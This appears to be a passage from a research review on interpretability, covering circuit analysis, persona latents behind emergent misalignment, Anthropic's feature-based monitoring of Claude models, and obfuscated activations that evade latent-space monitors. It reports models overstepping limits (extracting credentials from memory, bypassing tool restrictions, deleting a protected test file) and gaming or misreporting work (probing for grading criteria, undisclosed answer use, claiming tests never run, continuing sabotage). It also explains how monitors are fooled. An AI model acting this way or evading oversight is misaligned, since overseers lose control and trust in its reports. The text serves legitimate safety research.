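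Neuron reuse may be low partly because the lists are long. In these models, 10% of the neurons is at least 22,900, over a hundred times the number in Arora and colleagues' circuits. Most of these neurons probably have tiny effects, so their ranks could easily change from one prompt to the next. The few neurons that recurred were still important, since ablating them reduced accuracy on most tasks much more than ablating random neurons did.

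The attribution method also strongly affected which components a circuit contained. For circuits of heads and MLPs, the two methods' circuits for the same task shared only 23% of their combined components on average, while integrated gradients gave circuits for different tasks that shared 56%. Before concluding from two different circuits that the model handles the tasks differently, researchers should therefore check that the same method produced both.

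A model may use different circuits for different cases of the same simple task. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) divided addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each number, from one to eight. For each subtask, Sun measured the importance of every edge in Gemma 2 2B, then compared the rankings across subtasks. The subtasks fell into about five groups. Problems with the longer number first used different circuits from those with the longer number second, and swapping the two numbers could change accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. A circuit found on two-digit sums may therefore not explain how the model adds longer numbers.

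### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even a small network can contain many circuits that each produce the same behaviour, although researchers often write as if there were only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption on networks small enough to check exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

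They then tried to assign a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each neuron in these circuits. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations. They also started instead from two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that responded to interventions as each algorithm predicted. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, in 159 arrangements.

Some of the 85 circuits may share the same core and differ only in harmless additions, since the count did not require circuits to be minimal. Méloux and colleagues say that choosing the sparsest circuit would still not leave a single explanation. Larger networks had more explanations, and networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer. Language models are much larger and trained on far more tasks, so these results don't show whether they would have more explanations or fewer.

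Chen and colleagues looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2. Their method learns which edges to keep, sets the rest to zero, and penalises edges that an earlier circuit used. On the John-and-Mary task, it found one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289, out of about 32,500. Both produced the right name every time, but they had only 96 edges in common, or 4.1% of the distinct edges in the two circuits. Across 20 runs, the circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy and shared just 11 edges.

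The two circuits are not simply backups for each other. Removing the smaller one from the full model cut accuracy to 46%, slightly below chance, even though about 93% of the other circuit's edges remained. The shared edges may be essential, or the rest of the model may interfere once the smaller circuit is gone. A good completeness score therefore doesn't show that a circuit is unique.

The metric also affects how many circuits qualify. A circuit passes this test if it ranks the right name above the wrong one, so the test barely constrains the rest of its output. Chen and colleagues used another method for learning which edges to keep, and compared circuits trained only on the task with circuits trained to match GPT-2's full set of predictions. The least similar pair of task-trained circuits shared 6.4% of their combined edges, compared with 34% for the least similar pair trained to match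 GPT-2. The search itself may also create some of the variety, because zeroing tens of thousands of edges could make the remaining ones work differently than they normally do.

Yavuz avoided this kind of search by testing every subset of a small group of neurons. The prompts were two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", which three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters correctly answered "Scar". Yavuz selected 12 neurons for each question and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone, which asks for the main character. Across all the questions, this made the models prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing the activations of random neurons never did.

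Changing the answer rarely required all 12 neurons. On the Lion King question, between four and eight were enough, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two groups with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had a small preference for the right answer, but in 4 of the other 13. Yavuz chose the cutoff for a small preference after seeing some of the results, but the pattern makes sense because reversing a small preference takes fewer neurons.

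Méloux and colleagues point out that predicting or controlling a model may not require a unique explanation. A researcher who wants to remove a behaviour can test whether ablating one circuit is enough, even if other circuits exist. Alternative circuits matter more when the goal is to explain why the model gave a particular answer to a prompt. A search that penalises overlap between circuits can find some of them, and the researcher can then compare how each circuit's features respond to that prompt.

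## How developers have used these methods on their own models

Most of the experiments described so far used small or open models and tasks with short correct answers. OpenAI and Anthropic have also used these methods to investigate bad behaviour in their own large models. That behaviour can extend over a long conversation or hundreds of commands, and the developer may have to act before the evidence is complete.

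### OpenAI's search for the cause of emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in OpenAI's GPT-4o after fine-tuning it (training it further on a small dataset) on insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why such narrow training has broad effects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about code and eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad advice about cars suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

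To measure misalignment, they used 44 open-ended prompts and had another model grade the responses for malicious intent and for encouraging illegal or unethical acts. They then looked for the cause with an SAE of 2.1 million latents, trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model (the version not yet trained to act as an assistant). They measured how each latent's average activity on the 44 prompts changed after fine-tuning, then steered GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 latents that increased most. For the most effective latents, they adjusted the steering strength so that no more than 10% of responses were incoherent. This left ten latents that strongly controlled misalignment.

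Only one of those ten was also among the ten latents whose activity had increased most. The other nine ranked between 31st and 573rd. The activity ranking usefully cut 2.1 million candidates to 1,000, but testing only the top few would have missed most of the latents that mattered.

The latent with the strongest effect ranked tenth. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, such as a war criminal and a fictional villain. In chats, it was most active on prompts that try to get around a model's rules by telling it to play a character. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" latent. OpenAI calls it the "misaligned persona" latent in *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a shorter account of the same work.

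Adding this latent's direction to GPT-4o's activations produced misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment, almost completely in the model trained on insecure code but less in the one trained on bad legal information. These tests are good evidence that the direction can control the behaviour.

The steering results are weaker evidence about how much of the misalignment the latent caused at its ordinary strength. Subtracting a fixed vector from every token can make the model less villainous than it was before fine-tuning. Lowering the latent only to its level before fine-tuning would test this more directly. Some steered answers were also incoherent or ended abruptly, and the OpenAI researchers say that steering can feel like a "blunt instrument".

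The toxic persona latent doesn't account for all the bad behaviour. Steering with it produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while steering with a latent for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. None of the fine-tuned models showed the same pattern of bad behaviour as steering with any single latent produced. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned many kinds of character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthened the ones likely to give such answers. The steering results fit this explanation but don't test how fine-tuning produced the change.

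Wang and colleagues also propose using the latent's activity alone as an early warning of misalignment. Its activity rose more in every misaligned model they examined than in any aligned one. This is partly because they chose the latent from a ranking of how much each latent's activity rose in nine of the misaligned models. Training models on mixtures of good and bad data provided a better test. When only 5% of the data was bad, the latent's activity rose substantially, although the misalignment score was still 0. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

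The researchers acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case because they already knew which behaviour to look for, a model could grade it, and the fine-tuning was brief. When they ranked latents on the fine-tuning data instead of the misalignment prompts, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100. But the steering step needed prompts that brought out the known behaviour.

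### Latents for a helpful assistant

Fine-tuning also made some latents less active. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025), Tom Dupré la Tour examined the 1,000 latents whose activity fell the most. He strengthened each one in the misaligned models by adding a vector 0.4 times as long as a typical activation. For several latents, this made the models behave well again.

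Steering with the latent whose activity had fallen most worked best. It reduced both misalignment and incoherence to below 1% in every misaligned model, while the other effective latents made the answers less coherent. On web pages, the latent was most active on instructional explanations. In chats, it was the most active of all the latents at the end of the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Dupré la Tour therefore calls it the "assistant persona" latent.

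Many of the assistant latents repaired the misaligned models when restored, but suppressing them in the original model did little to make it misaligned. The toxic persona latent could both repair the misaligned models and misalign the original. Dupré la Tour infers that the toxic persona drives misalignment and the assistant latents protect against it.

Several protective latents might compensate for one another, as in the max(u, v) example. Or steering the model strongly towards any sober style of writing might make malicious output unlikely. Among the ten latents that best repaired the models, one was most active on notices of grief and remorse, and another on quotations in official announcements. Neither has much to do with being a helpful assistant. Suppressing the assistant latents in groups would help to distinguish these two explanations.

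Other researchers have reproduced emergent misalignment in open models, so outsiders can study it there. But they can't repeat the experiments on these latents, because OpenAI hasn't released GPT-4o's weights.

### Monitoring Claude Mythos Preview during training

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), which covers the model's capabilities and safety tests, describes a search for problems that Anthropic's staff might not have noticed. OpenAI's researchers, by contrast, knew which behaviour they wanted to explain. Anthropic's researchers trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, using a snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

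The researchers began with a list of concepts that included deception, unsafe behaviour, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). For each concept, an automated system generated pairs of texts, one with the concept and one without, which the researchers used to find matching SAE features. They then added features that had stood out in individual transcripts.

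The researchers then regularly sampled transcripts from post-training and recorded each feature's highest activation in each transcript. They flagged a transcript if that value was in the 99th percentile of a calibration set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters, and the researchers removed clusters in which the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as a fictional character's lies. They reviewed the most worrying of the remaining clusters by hand.

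The clustering is necessary because applying a 99th-percentile threshold to each of many features flags many harmless transcripts. With 50 independent features, an ordinary transcript would have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of exceeding at least one threshold. Anthropic doesn't report what share of bad episodes the procedure missed.

In one flagged episode, the model searched the file system for the criteria for grading its work, and a "strategic manipulation" feature was active. In another, it concluded it couldn't complete a browser task with its tools, so it found another way to run commands on the computer. Features for stealthy investigation and bypassing security were active during this episode.

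In a third episode, the model had to delete files, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool. It emptied the files instead, and a feature for guilt and shame over wrongdoing was active while it considered doing so. The solution was valid, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions that the model represents as moral.

These episodes show that developers can use the features to find transcripts worth reading, but not that the features caused the actions. The guilt feature, for instance, might have been active because the model represented the workaround as wrong, or because emptying a file resembles scenes of wrongdoing in its training text.

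Anthropic also writes that it sometimes fixed training problems that the monitoring revealed, but "never used feature activations as a direct training signal". If a training reward penalised an active deception feature, the model could learn to deceive without activating it, and the feature would then be useless as a detector. Monitoring can still affect training indirectly through human decisions. If staff repair every environment that activates a feature, the model learns from different episodes. This still puts some pressure on the model, though it seems much weaker than a penalty applied at every training step.

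### Features that both promote and inhibit transgression

Anthropic also investigated why earlier versions of the model sometimes took drastic steps to finish a task. In one case, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the fix with a digital signature, but the model had no credentials for signing. When the model reported this, the user replied that it had signed submissions before. The model then searched for credentials and eventually tried to extract them from another program's memory. A feature for unsafe or risky code was active at several points and peaked when the model proposed reading the memory.

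The researchers steered with this feature on the same transcript. Suppressing it reduced the search for credentials, because the model didn't consider the risky approach and worked on the task by ordinary means. Strengthening it also reduced the search, but the model often described the task as unsafe and refused to continue.

In other settings, moderately strengthening a feature tied to transgression made the bad action more likely, and the model mostly refused only at higher strengths. Such a feature can therefore promote transgression in some contexts and inhibit it in others, and its effect can reverse within a single context as it gets stronger. Testing only one steering strength could lead to either conclusion.

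Anthropic thinks these features represent both an action and disapproval of it, so strengthening a feature slightly makes the action more salient, while strengthening it a lot triggers a refusal. To support this, the researchers compared the unsafe-code feature with emotion vectors, which they had made by contrasting activations on stories about characters with different emotions. The ten most similar vectors were all for intense negative emotions, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged".

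That comparison is weak evidence. The top three emotion directions each had a cosine similarity of only 0.13 with the feature, so each accounts for less than 2% of its squared length (0.13² ≈ 0.017). The refusals are better evidence because they resulted from an intervention, although Anthropic shows the full curve for only one transcript.

This dual role limits what developers can safely do with such features. Ablating every feature with an alarming label might also remove some that lead the model to refuse. A monitor that relied on the unsafe-code feature could flag a model that was about to decline.

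### Calm, caution and destructive actions

The best-supported finding in the Mythos Preview analysis is about destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission or overwriting a colleague's work. Anthropic took real transcripts of its staff using Claude Code, its coding tool, cut each one off just before the destructive action, and had the model continue it many times. The researchers then steered the model with many emotion vectors, SAE features and persona vectors (directions for character traits).

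Steering with vectors for calm emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed", made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Vectors for frustration, paranoia, and traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist" had the opposite effect. The pattern was the same in unsteered transcripts, where the positive emotion vectors were more active before destructive actions than before comparable moments when the model stopped to think, and the vectors for negative emotions and careful traits were less active.

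Here the evidence from activity and from intervention agrees. Steering with positive and negative emotions had opposite effects, so it is unlikely that steering simply damaged the model. However, the researchers selected the vectors with reliable effects from a large panel, so chance may have inflated some of the effect sizes.

In a separate experiment, Anthropic tested whether the model behaves better because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers suppressed three vectors related to being tested or observed and compared the results with those from random controls, which were vectors for unrelated differences, such as a train arriving or leaving. Suppressing the test-related vectors moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly cooperation with harmful requests, and had only small effects on deception and power-seeking. Recognising a test therefore seems to have improved the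 model's behaviour somewhat, though this experiment also used an early version of the model.

### Where the features explained little

The researchers had less success explaining how post-training had changed the model's behaviour. They found no clear correlation between a feature's causal effect, as measured by steering, and the change in its activity over post-training. The effects of individual features often changed during training. Searching the training data for phrases and commands from the bad behaviour was sometimes more informative, because it found examples that had directly reinforced that behaviour.

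This fits Dupre la Tour and Mossing's expectation that OpenAI's first step, ranking latents by how much their activity changes, would work less well after broader training.

Anthropic also treats inactive features inconsistently. In one transcript, the model wrote a database query that returned the answer to its task, then used the answer without disclosing this. No concerning features were active when it wrote the query, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that the leak was an accident.

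In another transcript, the model deleted a test file it had been told not to modify. The activation verbalizer's output mentioned graders on about 10% of tokens, but no SAE feature for awareness of a grader was active. This time, Anthropic suggests that the SAE may have been too small to learn the feature. That is plausible, but the SAE could also have lacked a relevant feature in the database case. The broad query there may well have been an accident, but the inactive features add little evidence for that. Anthropic also didn't test whether the model's apparent awareness of a grader affected its behavior.

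### Later system cards

Anthropic used the SAE monitoring again for Claude Opus 4.7, but its later white-box analyses relied on a different method. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its interpretability analyses indicated Claude Mythos 5 was aware that its reckless actions were transgressive while it took them. A readout can establish only that the model represented the actions as transgressive, so "aware" may overstate the finding.

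Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) uses the newer method. A Claude model reads a transcript along with natural-language descriptions of the studied model's activations, and looks for places where the descriptions conflict with that model's stated reasoning or add to it. Claude then groups the findings, and people review them.

In one example, Opus 5 was checking expenses and found that two rules would count the same receipt twice. It wrote in its reasoning that it would include both charges and mention the overlap. The descriptions at those tokens included "maybe the grader is lenient", although the prompt had not mentioned a grader. The final report counted the receipt twice and did not mention the overlap.

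Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes the same procedure. In one case, the model claimed to have tested two strategies for a computer game, though it had no tool for running code. According to the activation descriptions, it had never run the test. The model may have represented this, but the verbalizer could also have inferred it from the surrounding conversation.

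The newer method describes possible motives in more detail, but it starts from a narrower set of transcripts. Anthropic used active features to choose which of Mythos Preview's training transcripts to examine. For the later models, it mainly examined transcripts that its behavioural monitoring had flagged, so the newer method is less likely to find a problem that doesn't show in the model's behaviour. The white-box analyses of Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also include no steering tests, so their conclusions are based on what was active, mostly in early snapshots of the models.

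Neither analysis repeats or revises the April statement about training signals. This doesn't show that Anthropic has changed its policy. However, the statement covered only feature activations in the training of Mythos Preview, not verbalizer descriptions, which a developer could also turn into a reward. Anthropic would need to say for each new model whether any readout of the activations, from SAE features or verbalizers, had contributed to training.

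Claude models write the descriptions, investigate the transcripts and group the findings, so their agreement may reflect assumptions shared within one family of models. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a similar concern about an earlier card. Human review helps, but the reviewers see findings that Claude has already selected and summarised.

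Outside testing has so far looked mainly at behaviour. Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, early access to Opus 5. AISI tested whether the model would sabotage safety research, and also read the model's written reasoning. When AISI gave the model transcripts in which sabotage had already begun, it actively continued the sabotage in 2 of 1,482 samples. AISI cautioned that models may be able to recognise a test and act on this without saying so. Checking that would require access to the model's activations, and AISI's published findings include no measurements of them.

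## What obfuscated activations are and what has been measured

An obfuscated activation lacks the pattern a monitor looks for, even though the behaviour still occurs. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview could flag a bad episode only if the matching features were active during it.

*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano et al., 2024) defines obfuscated activations relative to a particular monitor. The monitor D gives each activation h a score, D(h), for how strongly a concept such as harmfulness is present. The activation is obfuscated against D if D(h) is low even though the concept is clearly present in the prompt or the response. An activation can therefore be obfuscated against one monitor but not another. The definition covers both accidental and deliberate misses.

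For example, suppose a model has two-dimensional activations and gives a harmful answer whenever h₁ + h₂ is at least 3. If h₁ alone brought the sum to at least 3 in the harmful training examples, a probe would learn the direction (1,0). It would give (3,0) a score of 3 and (0,3) a score of 0, though both produce the harmful answer. A probe along (1,1) would detect both. If the harmful answer instead depended only on h₁, no activation could produce it and still score 0 on the first probe. The question for real models is how many different activations lead to the same behaviour.

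### Disguised text

Someone can also disguise a request by writing it in a cipher. This hides the meaning from anyone reading the text, but a model that can decode the cipher may still represent the meaning internally.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe for harmful intent on text in five simple ciphers. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random harmful example higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 50%. The probe's AUROC was about 60% when Llama 3.1 8B couldn't read the ciphers. After further training taught the model to read them, the same probe reached up to 98.85% without being retrained, compared with 99.90% on plain text.

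The score was low in the first case because the model hadn't decoded the text. Its activations therefore contained little for the probe to detect, and the model could hardly have acted on the request either. Once the model could decode the text, the harmful meaning appeared in its activations much as it does for plain text, so a probe may still detect harmful text that is disguised well enough to fool a human reader.

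An AUROC of 98.85% means that the probe ranks about one pair in 87 the wrong way round, while 99.90% means only one in 1,000. AUROC is a poor guide to performance at a low false-alarm rate. In the same study, a rival probe had an AUROC of 97.40%, but He and colleagues' probe improved on its recall at 1% false positives by 35.55%, so the rival can't have caught more than about 74% of harmful cases at that rate. He and colleagues note that they didn't test their probe against anyone trying to evade it.

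### Recall under ordinary jailbreaks and deliberate obfuscation

Bailey and colleagues ran that kind of test, mostly on Llama 3 8B. They trained probes to distinguish harmless conversations from harmful ones. Some probes read only the last token of the prompt, and others read every token of the response. Most of the probes combined scores from several layers.

The first attacks tested were ordinary jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a harmful answer but not to evade a monitor. The logistic and MLP probes had over 90% recall at a 1% false positive rate on the median type of jailbreak, although their training data included no jailbreaks. Mean-difference probes did worse, and probes applied to the response did best.

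Deliberate obfuscation could reduce recall from 100% to 0% while the model still complied with about 90% of harmful requests. These are worst-case figures, because they assume much more access to the model than an ordinary user has. With more realistic access, obfuscation only partly evaded the probes that read the response, and the model complied less often. That test used only 20 requests, so its numbers are imprecise.

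The researchers also tested anomaly detectors, which are trained on activations from ordinary prompts and flag anything unusual. These detectors still flagged the activations that evaded a probe. But they classed some other harmful activations as ordinary, and those usually evaded the probes applied to the prompt too. Some harmful behaviour can therefore start from activations that lie among the harmless ones, which is harder to attribute to a badly placed threshold.

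Obfuscation can arise even when nobody is trying to evade a monitor. Bailey and colleagues studied a version of Llama trained to scramble its own activations in response to harmful requests. Probes that read the prompt often had 0% recall on jailbreaks that succeeded against this model. A plausible explanation is that the defence works like a built-in harmfulness detector, so jailbreaks that evade it also tend to evade similar detectors outside the model. Probes that read the response still caught most of these jailbreaks, but the scores were much closer to those for harmless conversations.

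### Retraining the monitor

Bailey and colleagues repeatedly retrained a monitor on the obfuscated activations that had evaded it, for more than 70 rounds. The retrained monitor always had perfect recall on obfuscated activations from earlier rounds, but new ones kept evading it, which suggests there are too many kinds for a defender to collect examples of each. The model also kept complying with harmful requests, though for one of the two types of monitor the compliance rate settled at around 50%.

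The researchers conclude that no single direction for harmfulness is enough for a robust monitor. They saw no clear sign that the defender was making progress, but they acknowledge that a much longer contest might exhaust the supply of obfuscated activations. The experiment covered only probes that read the last token of the prompt, which were the easier kind to fool, so it doesn't show that retraining also fails for probes that read the whole response.

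They also kept the probe fixed and trained the model to be easier to monitor. Recall still fell to 0%, but this took 64 times as many optimisation steps, and the model then complied with 35% of harmful requests instead of 95%. This defence isn't robust, but making attacks this much harder could still be worthwhile.

### The obfuscation tax

To find out whether obfuscation harms performance on a harder task than refusing or complying, Bailey and colleagues had Gemma 2 2B write SQL, a language for querying databases. They used four monitors to detect SQL in the responses. One took the highest activation among 30 hand-picked SAE latents in each layer, another was a logistic probe on all the latents, and the other two were logistic and MLP probes on the original activations.

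Under obfuscation, all four monitors had recall near zero, and almost all the responses still contained SQL. But even without obfuscation, the monitor that used hand-picked latents had 0% recall at a false positive rate of 1%, though it had 100% at 2%. For that monitor, the fall in the latents' activity is therefore better evidence than the recall figure.

The researchers then ran the SQL on a test database to see whether it returned the right entries. Obfuscation made the code wrong more often as the monitors covered more of the model's 26 layers, and this trend was statistically clear for all four monitors. In the published version of the study, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) call this loss of performance the obfuscation tax.

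In the two-dimensional example, the tax would mean that h₂ can replace h₁ but works less well. The model might be able to produce text that looks like SQL from many different activations but need particular ones to work out the correct query. But the drop in accuracy could also come from general damage to the model, which very large steering vectors can also cause, and we can't tell which explanation is right from the accuracy of the SQL.

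Accuracy fell slightly more when the monitors used SAE latents. Bailey and colleagues suggest that the latents may cover more of the features the task depends on, so evading these monitors reduces accuracy more. They caution against drawing broad conclusions from this one case.

The tax also affects how to read the 90% compliance rate on harmful requests. The grader checked whether the responses were harmful, which is easier to achieve than correct SQL, so it may have missed a loss of quality, such as instructions that don't work. It is still an open question whether dangerous tasks that require difficult reasoning carry a similar tax. The answer is important because a large tax would limit what an attacker could gain.

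Models with a hidden trigger behave normally until the trigger appears in the prompt. One set of experiments on these models found a related trade-off, in which the conditions that made triggered prompts harder to detect also made the triggered behaviour less reliable. Detectors also did worse with a complex trigger than with a fixed phrase, so a good result on fixed phrases alone may give false confidence.

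### How far activations can move

Bailey and colleagues also looked for activations almost at right angles to the natural ones that would leave the model's output unchanged, but found none. In Llama, activations from two unrelated prompts typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.3 (an angle of about 73 degrees). Moving activations even that far from the natural ones changed the predictions so much that most of the text was incoherent. The KL divergence between the original and changed predictions was over 100, where 0 means they are identical.

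This negative result is tentative because a better search might succeed, but it suggests that a model's activations can't change arbitrarily without changing its behaviour.

But an activation doesn't need to move nearly that far to evade a linear probe. Suppose its component along the probe's direction is a tenth of its length. Removing that component reduces the probe's dot product to zero, yet the new activation's cosine similarity to the original is √(1 − 0.1²), or about 0.995. The failure to find nearly perpendicular activations therefore suggests a limit on how flexible the model's representations are, but that limit offers little protection to a single probe.

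### What changed between the two versions

The abstract of the 2026 version is more cautious than the 2024 preprint's. Bailey and colleagues now call their results "nuanced" and report that some probe architectures resist obfuscation better than others. They still conclude that activation-based monitors are not robust to a determined attacker, and that their suggestions only reduce this weakness.

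The abstract doesn't name the more robust architectures. In the preprint, probes that read the response were harder to fool than probes that read only the end of the prompt, and monitoring more layers caused a larger drop in SQL performance. Both findings favour monitors that draw on many tokens and layers. An attacker has to hide more evidence from these monitors while the model still does the task.

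The two abstracts also differ on SAEs. The preprint's abstract lists them among the defeated methods, along with probes and anomaly detectors, while the 2026 abstract gives only the other two as examples. This omission doesn't show that SAEs are robust. In the preprint's experiment, SAE-based monitors could miss SQL, though the evidence comes from one small model and one task. Neither abstract supports a general ranking of SAEs against other monitors.

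### Whether models can control their own activations

In the experiments on deliberate obfuscation, people caused the obfuscation. A model might also hide its own activations from a monitor. Later work, including *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), finds that models can learn to do this through training.

Models seem much less able to do this on request, without further training. In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (October 2026), Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues asked ten open models with 9 to 32 billion parameters to raise or lower scores computed from their own activations. When the models could choose their own sentences, Gemma 4 31B moved its scores by 24 points, on a scale where 100 points covers nearly the whole range of ordinary sentences. But another model of similar ability could move Gemma's scores about as much by choosing the sentences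 for it, so the result is only weak evidence that Gemma had any special access to its activations.

Keeping the sentence fixed ruled out this explanation. Three of the ten models then showed a small amount of control. The gap between trying to raise the scores and trying to lower them was 1.8 points in Qwen3.5 27B, 1.1 in Qwen3.6 27B, and 0.4 in Gemma 4 31B. For the other seven models, the gap was within 0.2 points of zero.

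Baldelli and colleagues then tested eight models against monitors for six concepts, including deception and immoral actions. The models had to repeat sentences that a monitor would flag. None learned to lower the monitors' average score across the six concepts. Qwen3.5 27B could raise the scores by about a point, but only when it hadn't been told what the monitor was detecting. Letting the models reason in writing beforehand gave them no lasting control over the scores. These results are reassuring about this ability in models of this size, but the researchers note that larger models might do better.

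They also cite a study in which Kowalski and co-workers told models not to think about a concept while copying a sentence unrelated to it. Probes for the concept missed it in most trials, which may seem to conflict with this finding. But the concept only became as hard to detect as if nobody had mentioned it, so the models were undoing the effect of the instruction. Hiding a concept that the text does express, as Baldelli and colleagues asked their models to do, is closer to what evading a monitor would require.

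Their monitors were also unreliable because the score for the same sentence drifted by tens of points over a session, whether the model received its real scores or random ones. This drift was unrelated to control and far larger than any lasting effect the models produced against the monitors. The length and content of a conversation could therefore push a flagged sentence below a fixed threshold even when the model made no attempt to hide it.

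## What each method still shows when activations are obfuscated

Other methods may still provide evidence about an obfuscated activation that a monitor misses. A toy case small enough to work out by hand shows which methods can, and why.

This example is the two-dimensional one from the previous section with a lower threshold, so the behaviour occurs whenever h₁ + h₂ is at least 2. The probe, trained on examples that used only h₁, reads h₁ and flags any value above 1.5.

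The table compares the two activations, using h₁ + h₂ as the metric and 0 as the reference value.

| Method | Known case, (3,0) | Obfuscated case, (0,3) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on h₁ | Reads 3 and flags it | Reads 0 and doesn't flag it |
| Ablating h₁ | Metric falls to 0, behaviour stops | Metric stays at 3, behaviour continues |
| Ablating h₂ | Metric stays at 3, behaviour continues | Metric falls to 0, behaviour stops |
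| Steering by −2 along h₁ | Metric falls to 1, behaviour stops | Metric falls to 1, behaviour stops |
| Attribution | 3 to h₁, 0 to h₂ | 0 to h₁, 3 to h₂ |

At (0,3), h₁ is already 0, so ablating it by setting it to 0 leaves the activation unchanged. The ablation therefore adds no evidence beyond the probe's reading, and neither result is evidence about h₂. A researcher could easily mistake the two results for two pieces of evidence that the concept is absent.

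Steering can cause the opposite mistake. Subtracting 2 from h₁ stops the behaviour at (0,3), although h₁ contributed nothing to it. A developer who suppressed the known feature and saw the behaviour stop might wrongly conclude that this feature had caused it.

Attribution assigns the whole effect of 3 to h₂, and ablating h₂ confirms this. However, neither result shows what h₂ represents. An SAE might have a latent for h₂ whose label has no obvious link to the behaviour. If the dictionary contains only h₁, the SAE reconstructs (0,3) as (0,0), and attribution assigns the effect of 3 to the reconstruction error.

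The Jacobian lens might do better than the probe because it takes its directions from effects on the output. Suppose the behaviour is producing a particular word. If h₁ and h₂ promote that word equally in every context, the lens learns the direction (1,1) and scores the activation at 3. But if h₂ promotes the word in only one context out of 1,000, the average slope for h₂ is 0.001 and the score falls to 0.003. An activation verbalizer could also mention something related to h₂, though it might not name the behaviour.

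Even attribution can mislead if the researcher chooses a poor reference activation. The activation (−2,3) doesn't produce the behaviour, because its coordinates add up to 1. If it is the reference for (0,3), attribution assigns the whole difference of 2 to h₁ and none to h₂, which is the same in both. That correctly explains why the two cases differ, but it hides the role of h₂, which pushed the metric above the threshold.

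### Searching for a sign and tracing back from a behaviour

The probe fails in the toy case because it looks for a sign that researchers already know. Attribution starts from the observed behaviour and traces back to what produced it, so it can find h₂ without earlier examples of h₂. It shows that h₂ affects the behaviour, but not what h₂ represents.

The researcher could try to label h₂ by finding other texts on which it is high, or by tracing which words in the prompt raised it. This might not work in a real model, because a person may be unable to interpret the causal path even though it exists. For example, 1,000 directions might each contribute 0.003 to the metric instead of one direction contributing 3. Their attributions would still add up to 3, but ablating any one of them would have almost no effect, and a graph that drops small contributions would leave them all out.

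Tracing also requires someone to have noticed the behaviour. If a model writes code with a hidden flaw and nobody recognises the flaw, there is no metric to differentiate. A probe, by contrast, can raise an alarm before anyone has read the output.

This argument rests on a toy case with two known coordinates and an exactly linear metric. There is less direct evidence from real models, and some of it shows that tracing can fail too. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) studied a model whose prompts included a hint from an authority. The study patched activations from runs without the hint into runs with it, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct answer returned. No test found more recovery in cases where behaviour had changed than in controls. The behaviour was detectable from outside the model, but the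 researchers couldn't trace it to a compact site inside.

They suggest that their methods may have been too limited to find the mechanism. The negative result is also hard to interpret because they limited the recovery scores to between 0 and 1 and the two groups had different denominators. Still, a behaviour that is easy to observe may have many causes.

### Checking whether the usual cause explains a new case

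In the toy case, a researcher who knows nothing about h₂ can still show that something other than h₁ caused the behaviour. On the known examples, h₁ accounts for the whole metric. At (0,3), h₁ predicts a metric of 0, but the actual metric is 3. The probe's reading of 0 is informative here because the researcher knows that the behaviour occurred anyway.

*Heuristic Arguments*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes a similar check. It would find features that explain why a model scores well on a set of reference inputs, then use those features to predict its score on a new input. If they can't explain a high score on the new input, the model probably achieved it for a different reason.

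Researchers call this mechanistic anomaly detection. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, by the Alignment Research Center, illustrates it with a model that predicts what the cameras in a vault will show. The model normally predicts an image of a diamond because it predicts that the diamond will still be there. If it instead predicts that a robber will substitute a fake, it still predicts the same image, but for a different reason. Another of the article's examples is closer to the toy case. When asked whether at least one of two propositions is true, a model may answer yes because it represents the first as true or because it represents the second as true. A detector that checks only for the first representation would miss cases where the answer depends on the second.

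ARC acknowledges that it didn't yet have an adequate definition of an "explanation", and that finding explanations for the relevant behaviours might prove impossible.

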